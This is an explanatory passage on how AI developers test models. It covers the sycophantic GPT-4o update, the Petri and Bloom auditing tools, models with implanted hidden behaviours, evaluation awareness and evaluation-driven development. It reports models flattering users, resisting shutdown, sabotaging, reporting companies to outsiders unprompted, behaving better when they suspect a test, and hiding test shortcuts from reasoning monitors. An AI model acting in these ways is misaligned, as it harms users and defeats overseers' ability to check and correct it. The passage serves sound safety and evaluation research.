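Developers now use the same basic idea in red teaming, where people try to make a model misbehave before its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists internal and external red teaming among the checks for the company's most advanced models. But a model could show sycophancy, the fault that prompted this account, without anyone trying to provoke it.

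### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested it in several ways, and most of the results were reassuring:

| Check | Result or focus |
|---|---|
| Fixed test sets for skills, chat and personality | Generally good results |
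| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user |
| A trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process |

The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

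Sycophancy tests already existed, and Ren and colleagues had included one in their 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks. That test measured whether a model repeats the user's opinion, so it might not have detected flattery or encouragement of rash plans. Still, OpenAI knew about the risk and could have tried to build a suitable test before the launch.

OpenAI's early explanation for the fault is that it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

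If this explanation is right, the trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to please people in the moment would tend to do well on both the reward and the trial. The experts' unease was more informative because it came from a different kind of judgment.

By Sunday 27 April, two days of monitoring real use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people.

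Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the trial with users looked good. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some updates.

A sycophancy evaluation makes it less likely that sycophancy will go undetected before a release again, but it doesn't detect faults that nobody has thought to measure. Giving expert testers more influence could help catch those faults. How much influence they should have depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account describes only one launch, in which their unease was justified.

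### Using one model to test another

Expert testers can hold only a limited number of conversations before a launch. In automated auditing, another model does much of this work. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation or behaviour to investigate, such as a model resisting shutdown. An "auditor" model then invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. The auditor can play the user and simulate tools and their results. If one approach fails, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another.

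A judge model then scores each transcript for problems such as deception and sycophancy, so researchers know which to read first. This is similar to Dynabench with models in place of people, but it can cover long conversations and tasks that involve tools.

In a first trial of Petri, Anthropic used 111 instructions to test 14 models. The tool found problems in all of them, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reported. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the comparison very provisional, because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual situations and the auditor can find only what it can provoke. It advised reading the transcripts as well as the scores.

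Some models, given broad powers in an imaginary company, found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders. To investigate, Anthropic changed one feature of the scenario at a time, much as CheckList does with sentences. The models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders weren't involved. But they sometimes reported a company for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. They may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. Testing the original scenario alone could not have revealed this.

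Petri is meant for exploring, so it doesn't reliably measure how common a behaviour is. Anthropic released a second tool, Bloom, to do this in December 2025 (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Bloom works in four stages. First, a model analyses a description of a single behaviour. Second, a model writes many scenarios that might provoke it. Third, a model acts out each scenario with the model under test. Fourth, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

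A combined safety score could hide large differences between a model's results on separate tests. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four kinds of bad behaviour. Kimi K2 Thinking encouraged users' delusions in only 2% of conversations, but its rates for the other three behaviours, which included sabotage and resisting shutdown, ranged from 42% to 74%.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers seldom know how often a model misbehaves, so they can't easily check whether an auditing tool is right. Gupta and colleagues addressed this problem by creating ten versions of Claude models with secret instructions to behave in odd ways. They hid the instructions from the models that ran and graded the test, and compared each version with an ordinary Claude model.

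Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases. The rate for one habit, defending objects, was around 70% in the altered model and close to zero in the ordinary one, so false alarms were rare for that habit. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. Bloom's result was therefore correct, and the researchers had wrongly assumed that the ordinary model lacked the habit.

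Bloom had a description of each behaviour to look for, so its result of nine out of ten doesn't measure its chance of finding an unexpected fault. An earlier Anthropic agent searched more broadly, holding hundreds of conversations in parallel, and uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. For larger comparisons, Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Auditing agents' success varied greatly with how researchers had implanted the behaviour. The agents found it more easily if the model had learned it from documents than from demonstrations, and less easily if the model had been trained to resist discovery. A fault with a narrow trigger, like the secret phrase in one of the emergent misalignment experiments, could be even harder to find.

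False alarms and misses also depend on the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. This comparison may favor Claude models, because the researchers had refined Bloom's instructions by correcting the mistakes of their two best judges, both Claude models. Strong disagreements between Opus 4.1 and the human scorers usually came from technical jargon or borderline cases.

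Repeating the judgment doesn't solve this problem, because a consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. Claude judges almost always gave a transcript the same score on a second reading, while GPT-5's scores varied more.

The results also depend on the auditor, the model that acts out the scenarios. One of the odd habits was to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The altered and ordinary models differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale when Opus 4.1 was the auditor, but by only about 1 point when GPT-5 was. A low score can therefore mean that the model behaves well or that the auditor wasn't good at provoking the bad behavior.

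These tools have nevertheless become part of normal development. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic combined Petri with Bloom and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company would control it.

Developers can also use an auditor to check whether a fix works outside the tests that guided it, because the auditor can invent new scenarios. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes such a check for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals. The auditor must disguise a harmful request in a new way, for example as a role-play, instead of reusing a known template. The model's response scores 1 if it clearly refuses and between 8 and 10 if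 it gives detailed practical help.

Memorisation is less of a problem with new scenarios than with a fixed benchmark. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so if it didn't recognise a tactic as harmful, it could miss it in both roles. Using a different model as the judge, or having people read a sample of the low-scoring conversations, would reduce that risk.

### When models recognise tests

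A model may behave better in an audit if it recognises that it is probably in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic says that models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour in the first Petri trial, but it tended to speculate about whether it was in a test, which Anthropic said made precise comparisons with other models harder.

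Such speculation makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have. Some evidence suggests that awareness affects results. When Anthropic removed Bloom conversations that seemed unrealistic or in which the model showed awareness of being tested, the measured rate of the unwanted behaviour rose. But the removed conversations may have differed in other ways, so the rise doesn't prove that awareness made the models behave better.

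Developers have mainly responded by making tests more realistic. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against test recognition and 70 new scenarios. Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model with its real instructions and the software that would surround it in normal use. This removes some obvious clues that the model is being tested, but a more capable model may notice subtler ones. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how auditing and monitoring are likely to change, and its title suggests that both may become harder.

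### When training removes the warning sign

Many developers look for misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning may explicitly describe a shortcut, such as making a test pass without solving the task. It works as a warning only while it reflects what the model does.

Training can break the connection between how often a model mentions shortcuts and how often it takes them. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 100 of 1,000 tasks and openly discusses 90 of them in its written reasoning. Its developer then penalises any such mention during training. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If it still takes 100 after training but discusses only 30, an evaluation that counts only the discussed shortcuts will show a fall of two thirds, even though the number of hidden shortcuts has risen from 10 to 70.

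Developers can instead penalise a shortcut only when they detect it in the model's actions, for example by checking whether the model changed a test file. If they leave the model's reasoning out of the reward, they can compare that reasoning with the actions to see whether it is leaving out more of what the model does.

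## Should evaluations be written before the model is built?

OpenAI added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process only after a sycophantic update had reached users. In evaluation-driven development, a team writes evaluations before or alongside a system and uses the results to decide what to change. Before changing the training reward, a team working this way might have written prompts likely to elicit flattery from a chatbot, then run them on every new version.

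### What the idea borrows from programming

Writing evaluations before the model is built follows the example of test-driven development, a method for writing ordinary software. The programmer writes a small test for a feature that doesn't exist yet and watches it fail. She then writes just enough code to pass the test, and tidies the code while rerunning the test to check that the feature still works.

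*An Evaluation-Centric Paradigm for Scientific Visualization Agents* (2025) proposes the same approach for AI agents that turn scientific data into pictures. Developers would start with tests of single steps, such as loading a dataset, and move on to longer tasks once the agent passed. The paper doesn't test this approach against another.

Testing a model differs from testing ordinary software in several ways. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* that software testing assumes a program behaves the same way each time, while agents behave probabilistically. Suppose a team has 50 regression tests and its model passes each one 98% of the time. Its chance of passing all 50 in one run is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the team treated any failure as a bug, as a programmer would, it would get a false alarm in almost two runs out of three.

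A task can also have many acceptable answers. In one visualization task, an agent has to show a potted tree with a brown pot, silver branches and golden leaves. Many camera angles and shades would do, so comparing the picture with a single correct image wouldn't work. The researchers used an LLM judge to look at the picture and scripts to check the settings in the graphics software.

A programmer can stop when every test passes, but a model's score is only an estimate of its true success rate. If a model passes 47 of 50 cases, that rate could easily be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. A programmer can also often fix one function and leave the rest alone, while finetuning changes parameters that affect all of a model's behaviour.

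Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) therefore extend evaluation past the launch in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*. Their process has four steps:

1. Write a plan based on what users need, what the law requires and which failures would do the most harm.
2. Choose benchmarks and write test cases with experts, adding synthetic cases for rare situations.
3. Test the system before launch and monitor it in use, looking at intermediate steps as well as final answers.
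4. Use the results to change both the system and the tests.

Xia and colleagues applied this process to an assistant for Australian tax professionals. After a first round with standard metrics, tax professionals and representatives of the tax office helped write more specific cases. The tests exposed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, which the developers then worked on. The paper gives no scores from before and after the changes, and the researchers' part of the project ended before launch, so the case shows that a team can follow the process, but not that doing so leads to a better product.

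### Tests first or errors first?

Anthropic recommends evaluation-driven development, mainly because writing a test forces people to decide what they want. Two engineers can read the same specification and form different ideas of how the system should handle an unusual case. They have to settle the difference before they can write the test's correct answer.

A team that waits to write evaluations until the system is running has to work out its standard of success from a live product, and may accept whatever the product already does. If an assistant has been granting refunds two days after the deadline, someone who bases tests on its past decisions could record this mistake as correct behaviour.

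Anthropic also uses early tests to plan features that current models can't handle well. It reruns the tests when a new model arrives to see which features have become practical.

In their guide to evaluating AI products, Husain and Shankar (2025) generally advise against eval-driven development. They argue that language models can fail in so many ways that a team can't predict what will break. A team that writes tests for imagined errors may get stuck deciding what to measure or spend time on metrics that have no effect on quality. They recommend reading real outputs first, then writing tests only for the errors found there that matter enough to justify them.

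Both sides make substantial concessions. Husain and Shankar accept that an early test can make sense when a team knows exactly what success looks like, for example when a chatbot must never mention competitors. Anthropic suggests taking the first tasks from real failures, bug reports and manual checks, which is close to what Husain and Shankar recommend. Claude Code began with feedback from employees and users, and the evaluations came later. Bolt, another company in Anthropic's account, already had a widely used agent when it started building evaluations.

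The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a team can foresee. The CheckList experiment offers some evidence that forethought helps, since people with a list of skills to test found more than twice as many faults as people without one. But the participants were testing a finished model and could see its outputs as they worked. Some faults are much easier to foresee than others. OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy before its faulty update, but few people would have guessed that finetuning a model on insecure code could lead it to recommend violence.

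Tests written in advance can also be wrong, and a team may not notice until it reads the outputs. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce scientific results. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were partly random, so they could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. The software may account for part of the increase, but a team that trusted the first score could have spent months trying to fix a weakness that hardly existed.

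The sensible compromise is to write tests early for rules the team already knows and to find the rest by reading outputs. This works only if the team also starts reading outputs early.

### An invented example: deciding refund requests

Suppose an online shop wants to finetune a model to handle refund requests. Customers can return unused items within 30 days and faulty ones within a year, and staff deal with suspected fraud. The model can approve a request, refuse it or refer it to a person. This example and its numbers are made up.

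**Defining a correct decision.** Two experienced employees separately decide 50 past requests and agree on 41. Most of the nine disagreements arise because the written policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days start when the customer orders the item or when it arrives. The manager chooses the day it arrives. She also decides that the shop can launch the model if it wrongly refuses no more than 3% of requests and wrongly approves no more than 5%. She sets no limit on unnecessary referrals because each takes only a few minutes of staff time.

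**Setting aside a final test set.** Before anyone runs a model, the team draws 400 recent requests at random. Two employees each decide all 400, which takes 40 hours at three minutes per decision. The developers don't look at these requests, and they leave all requests from these customers out of the training data.

**Writing the first cases.** The team writes 40 other cases, of which the model should approve 20, refuse 12 and refer 8. Some fall on day 30 or 31, because that boundary matters under the policy. The cases include all three outcomes so that a model that always gives the same answer won't score well. Anthropic took the same precaution when it tested Claude's use of web search, by writing some questions that needed a search and others that didn't.

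In a baseline run, the original model, with the policy in its prompt, gets 28 of the 40 cases right according to the grader. Approving every case would get 20 right.

A developer reads all 12 failures and finds that the model was right in three. It had approved the refund minus postage, as the policy requires, but the grader didn't count this as an approval, so the real baseline is 31 out of 40. In four others, the model counted the days from the order date. In the last five, the customer threatened to leave a bad review and the model approved a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The team had foreseen mistakes about dates but hadn't thought of threats.

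The team fixes the grader and adds 30 cases about dates. It also writes 15 pairs of requests in which both requests give the same facts, but one is polite and the other includes a threat. The model should make the same decision on both. The development set now has 100 cases.

**Checking the grader against people.** A program can check the decisions, but the model also writes an explanation to the customer, and the team uses an LLM judge for that. Staff grade 100 explanations without seeing the judge's verdicts:

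| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accept | 78 | 2 |
| Staff reject | 8 | 12 |

The judge agrees with the staff on 90 explanations but misses 8 of the 20 bad ones. Six of those promise payment by a date that the shop can't guarantee. The team adds a question about promised dates to the judge's instructions and repeats the comparison on 100 new explanations. This time the judge catches 18 of 20 bad ones.

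The team finetunes six versions of the model on past decisions. The best gets 93 of the 100 development cases right. The team then opens the final set and runs this version and the original model once each on its 400 locked requests. The finetuned model gets 344 right (86%) and the original gets 312 (78%). A score below 93% is expected, because the team chose this version by its development score.

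Only the finetuned model is right on 52 requests, and only the original is right on 20. The standard error of the 8-point gain is therefore about 2.1 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The finetuned model's 56 mistakes are 30 unnecessary referrals, 17 wrong approvals (4.3% of all requests) and 9 wrong refusals (2.3%). The rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals are both within the manager's limits. But with only nine wrong refusals in the sample, their true rate could plausibly be about 4%, so she launches the model with a person checking every refusal.

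If the developers read the 56 mistakes and retrain the model to fix them, the locked set becomes part of the development set. They will need a new locked set before the next launch.

### How Tülu 3's builders checked their own decisions

The Allen Institute for AI worked similarly, on a much larger scale, when it finetuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models. In *Tülu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues listed the skills they wanted, such as mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, and chose development benchmarks for each. Scores on those benchmarks guided their choice of data, training methods and settings. They also prepared a second suite of benchmarks that covered every skill except safety, and didn't look at their models' scores on it during development.

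Afterwards they ran earlier versions of the models on this unseen suite to find out which of their decisions had been right. The final models had the best average on both suites, or tied for it, so the decisions held up overall. Results for individual skills were more mixed. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter model after its first stage of finetuning, with the full data mixture and with one kind of data removed:

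| Training data | MATH (development) | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | IFEval (development) | IFEval-OOD (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 31.5 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| Without mathematics data | 23.5 | 23.3 | 70.6 | 18.3 |
| Without persona data | 30.1 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 18.0 |

The mathematics data improved both mathematics tests by 8 or 9 points, so it was a good choice by either measure. The persona data consists of synthetic examples, some written to teach precise instruction following. It raised the score on IFEval by 19 points but made no measurable difference on IFEval-OOD. IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction, and IFEval-OOD uses 52 new kinds, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

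Later training raised the score on the unseen test from 17.6 to 24.3, so the test was not too hard to show progress. The persona data therefore seems to have taught the model mainly to follow the kinds of instructions in IFEval. From the development score alone, this would have looked like a large general improvement.

Lambert and colleagues also conclude that models in general overfit to IFEval. Meta's own finetuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, scored 88.0 on IFEval and 34.5 on the new test. This gap is weaker evidence of overfitting, because the new instructions may just be harder.

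Formatting seems to have distorted the mathematics results. Later training raised the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model's MATH score from 53.7 to 63.0, but its DeepMind Mathematics score only rose from 49.7 to 49.8. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. The models had learned to use it even where DeepMind Mathematics didn't require it, which sometimes disrupted their reasoning and sometimes caused grading errors. Lambert and colleagues suspect that this explains most of the difference. If they are right, the score on the unseen test understates what the model learned, but it also reflects a habit that could annoy users.

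Unseen tests can also reveal progress that the development tests miss. During the same training, the larger model's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval slipped from 92.9 to 92.4, but it was already so high that it had little room to improve. On a harder unseen coding test with 148 tasks, the same model went from 18 solved to 32. The smaller model fell from 17 to 11, though a change of six tasks could be chance.

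### The evaluation suites for Olmo 2 and Olmo 3

The institute used the same separation for its Olmo base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development tests largely carried over to a held-out suite, and urges all developers to declare which tests they held out.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues expanded the suite to 43 tasks, more than four times as many as before. They designed it using about 23,000 scores from 70 existing models built elsewhere. They grouped benchmarks that ranked those models similarly, then moved a few benchmarks by hand so that each group had a single format. The groups suited the decisions they had to make, since adding more code to the training data should affect all coding tests, not just one.

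They also used older models to learn which metrics give useful results at which size. They used an easier version of the suite to guide experiments with small models, and the main version to guide decisions about the full-sized ones. The tests therefore came before the finished model but after many earlier ones, and the team kept adjusting them during development. This approach is somewhere between Anthropic's advice and Husain and Shankar's.

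Comparing Olmo 3 with its predecessor at the same size, 32 billion parameters, gives an idea of how well the development gains carried over:

| Test | Olmo 2 | Olmo 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, development average | 53.9 | 61.9 | +8.0 |
| Mathematics, held out | 22.0 | 29.6 | +7.6 |
| Code, development average | 20.5 | 39.7 | +19.2 |
| Code, held out | 8.2 | 21.8 | +13.6 |
| Science multiple choice, development average | 75.3 | 74.5 | −0.8 |
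| Harder multiple choice (MMLU-Pro), held out | 46.9 | 49.7 | +2.8 |

The large improvements in mathematics and code clearly extended beyond the tests the team had been watching. Comparisons with other companies' models are less clear. Olmo 3 trailed Qwen 2.5 by about 9 points on the development coding tests and by 18.5 on the held-out one, much as it did in mathematics. But it trailed Google's Gemma 3 by 2 points on the development tests and beat it by 4 on the held-out one.

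These held-out tests closely resemble the development tests, so they can't show whether the improvements carry over to real work. The laboratory had also already used one of the four held-out tests for Olmo 3's base models, BIG-Bench Hard, as a development test for Tülu 3.

### Does evaluating first lead to better systems?

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 provide good evidence for keeping some tests unseen, but they don't show whether writing tests first is better than starting by looking for errors in outputs. To find out, one would need to give several teams the same task and budget, have some write tests first and others read outputs first, and compare their systems on a test that neither group had seen. Anthropic, like Husain and Shankar, argues from experience and cites no such experiment.

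Research on building agents more generally has the same weakness. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled tests of individual methods were common, but evidence from real engineering work or long-term use was more limited. The least-studied stage was deciding what the system should do, which is where writing tests first ought to help most.

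In Xia and colleagues' review, 29% of 134 academic sources reported using evaluation results to improve an agent, compared with 81% of 27 industry sources. But the industry sources were mainly evaluation tools and platforms, whose makers have a reason to describe such improvements, so we can't infer from the 81% figure what most companies do.

Rafique and Mišić's 2013 meta-analysis covers studies of test-driven development in ordinary software. Any benefits there would be only indirect evidence about language models, because tests of ordinary software give stable results and a programmer can usually fix the code that failed without retraining anything.

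A controlled experiment by Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, is closer to the subject. In it, one language model repeatedly rewrote the program that controls how another model carries out a task, for example when it searches for information. The programs stayed relatively poor and improved little when the first model got no evaluation results, but results from a random part of the tests made them almost as good as results from the full set did. Feedback from evaluations clearly helped, but the tests existed from the start in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether it matters when people write them.

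### What it costs

Luo and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the amount of computing. Each search produced 80 programs, and running all of them on 300 tasks would take 24,000 runs. Their method runs the first 10 programs on every task to find which tasks best separate good programs from bad ones. It runs each later program on only 60 tasks, mostly the same ones, and saves extra runs for choosing among the best candidates at the end.

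This took about half as many runs as testing everything, and the chosen programs did better on average in most settings. Each setting had only three searches, so small differences could be due to chance. Using the same informative tasks for every program also made comparisons more reliable. In a replay of earlier searches, the method ranked 73% of closely matched pairs correctly, compared with 63% when each program got its own random tasks.

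Expert time is harder to save. The refund team needed 40 hours just to label its final set, and FrontierCode's maintainers spent that long on a single task, partly because they tried to cheat their own graders. The visualization researchers found that scripts for checking individual tasks made grading more reliable but took extra work to write and maintain. At Anthropic, a central team maintains the shared software, while people who know the product or its users write most of the tasks. Anthropic warns that teams tend to underrate evaluations because the work comes before the benefits.

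A team can also tune a system to its own tests, as happened with the persona data and IFEval, even if nobody outside sees them. Writing the tests first doesn't prevent this small-scale adaptive overfitting, and if anything it gives the team longer to adapt to them. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by dividing each benchmark into one set for the search, a second for checking its progress and a third for scoring the chosen programs. A small company that does the same will have to label more cases than it uses for development.
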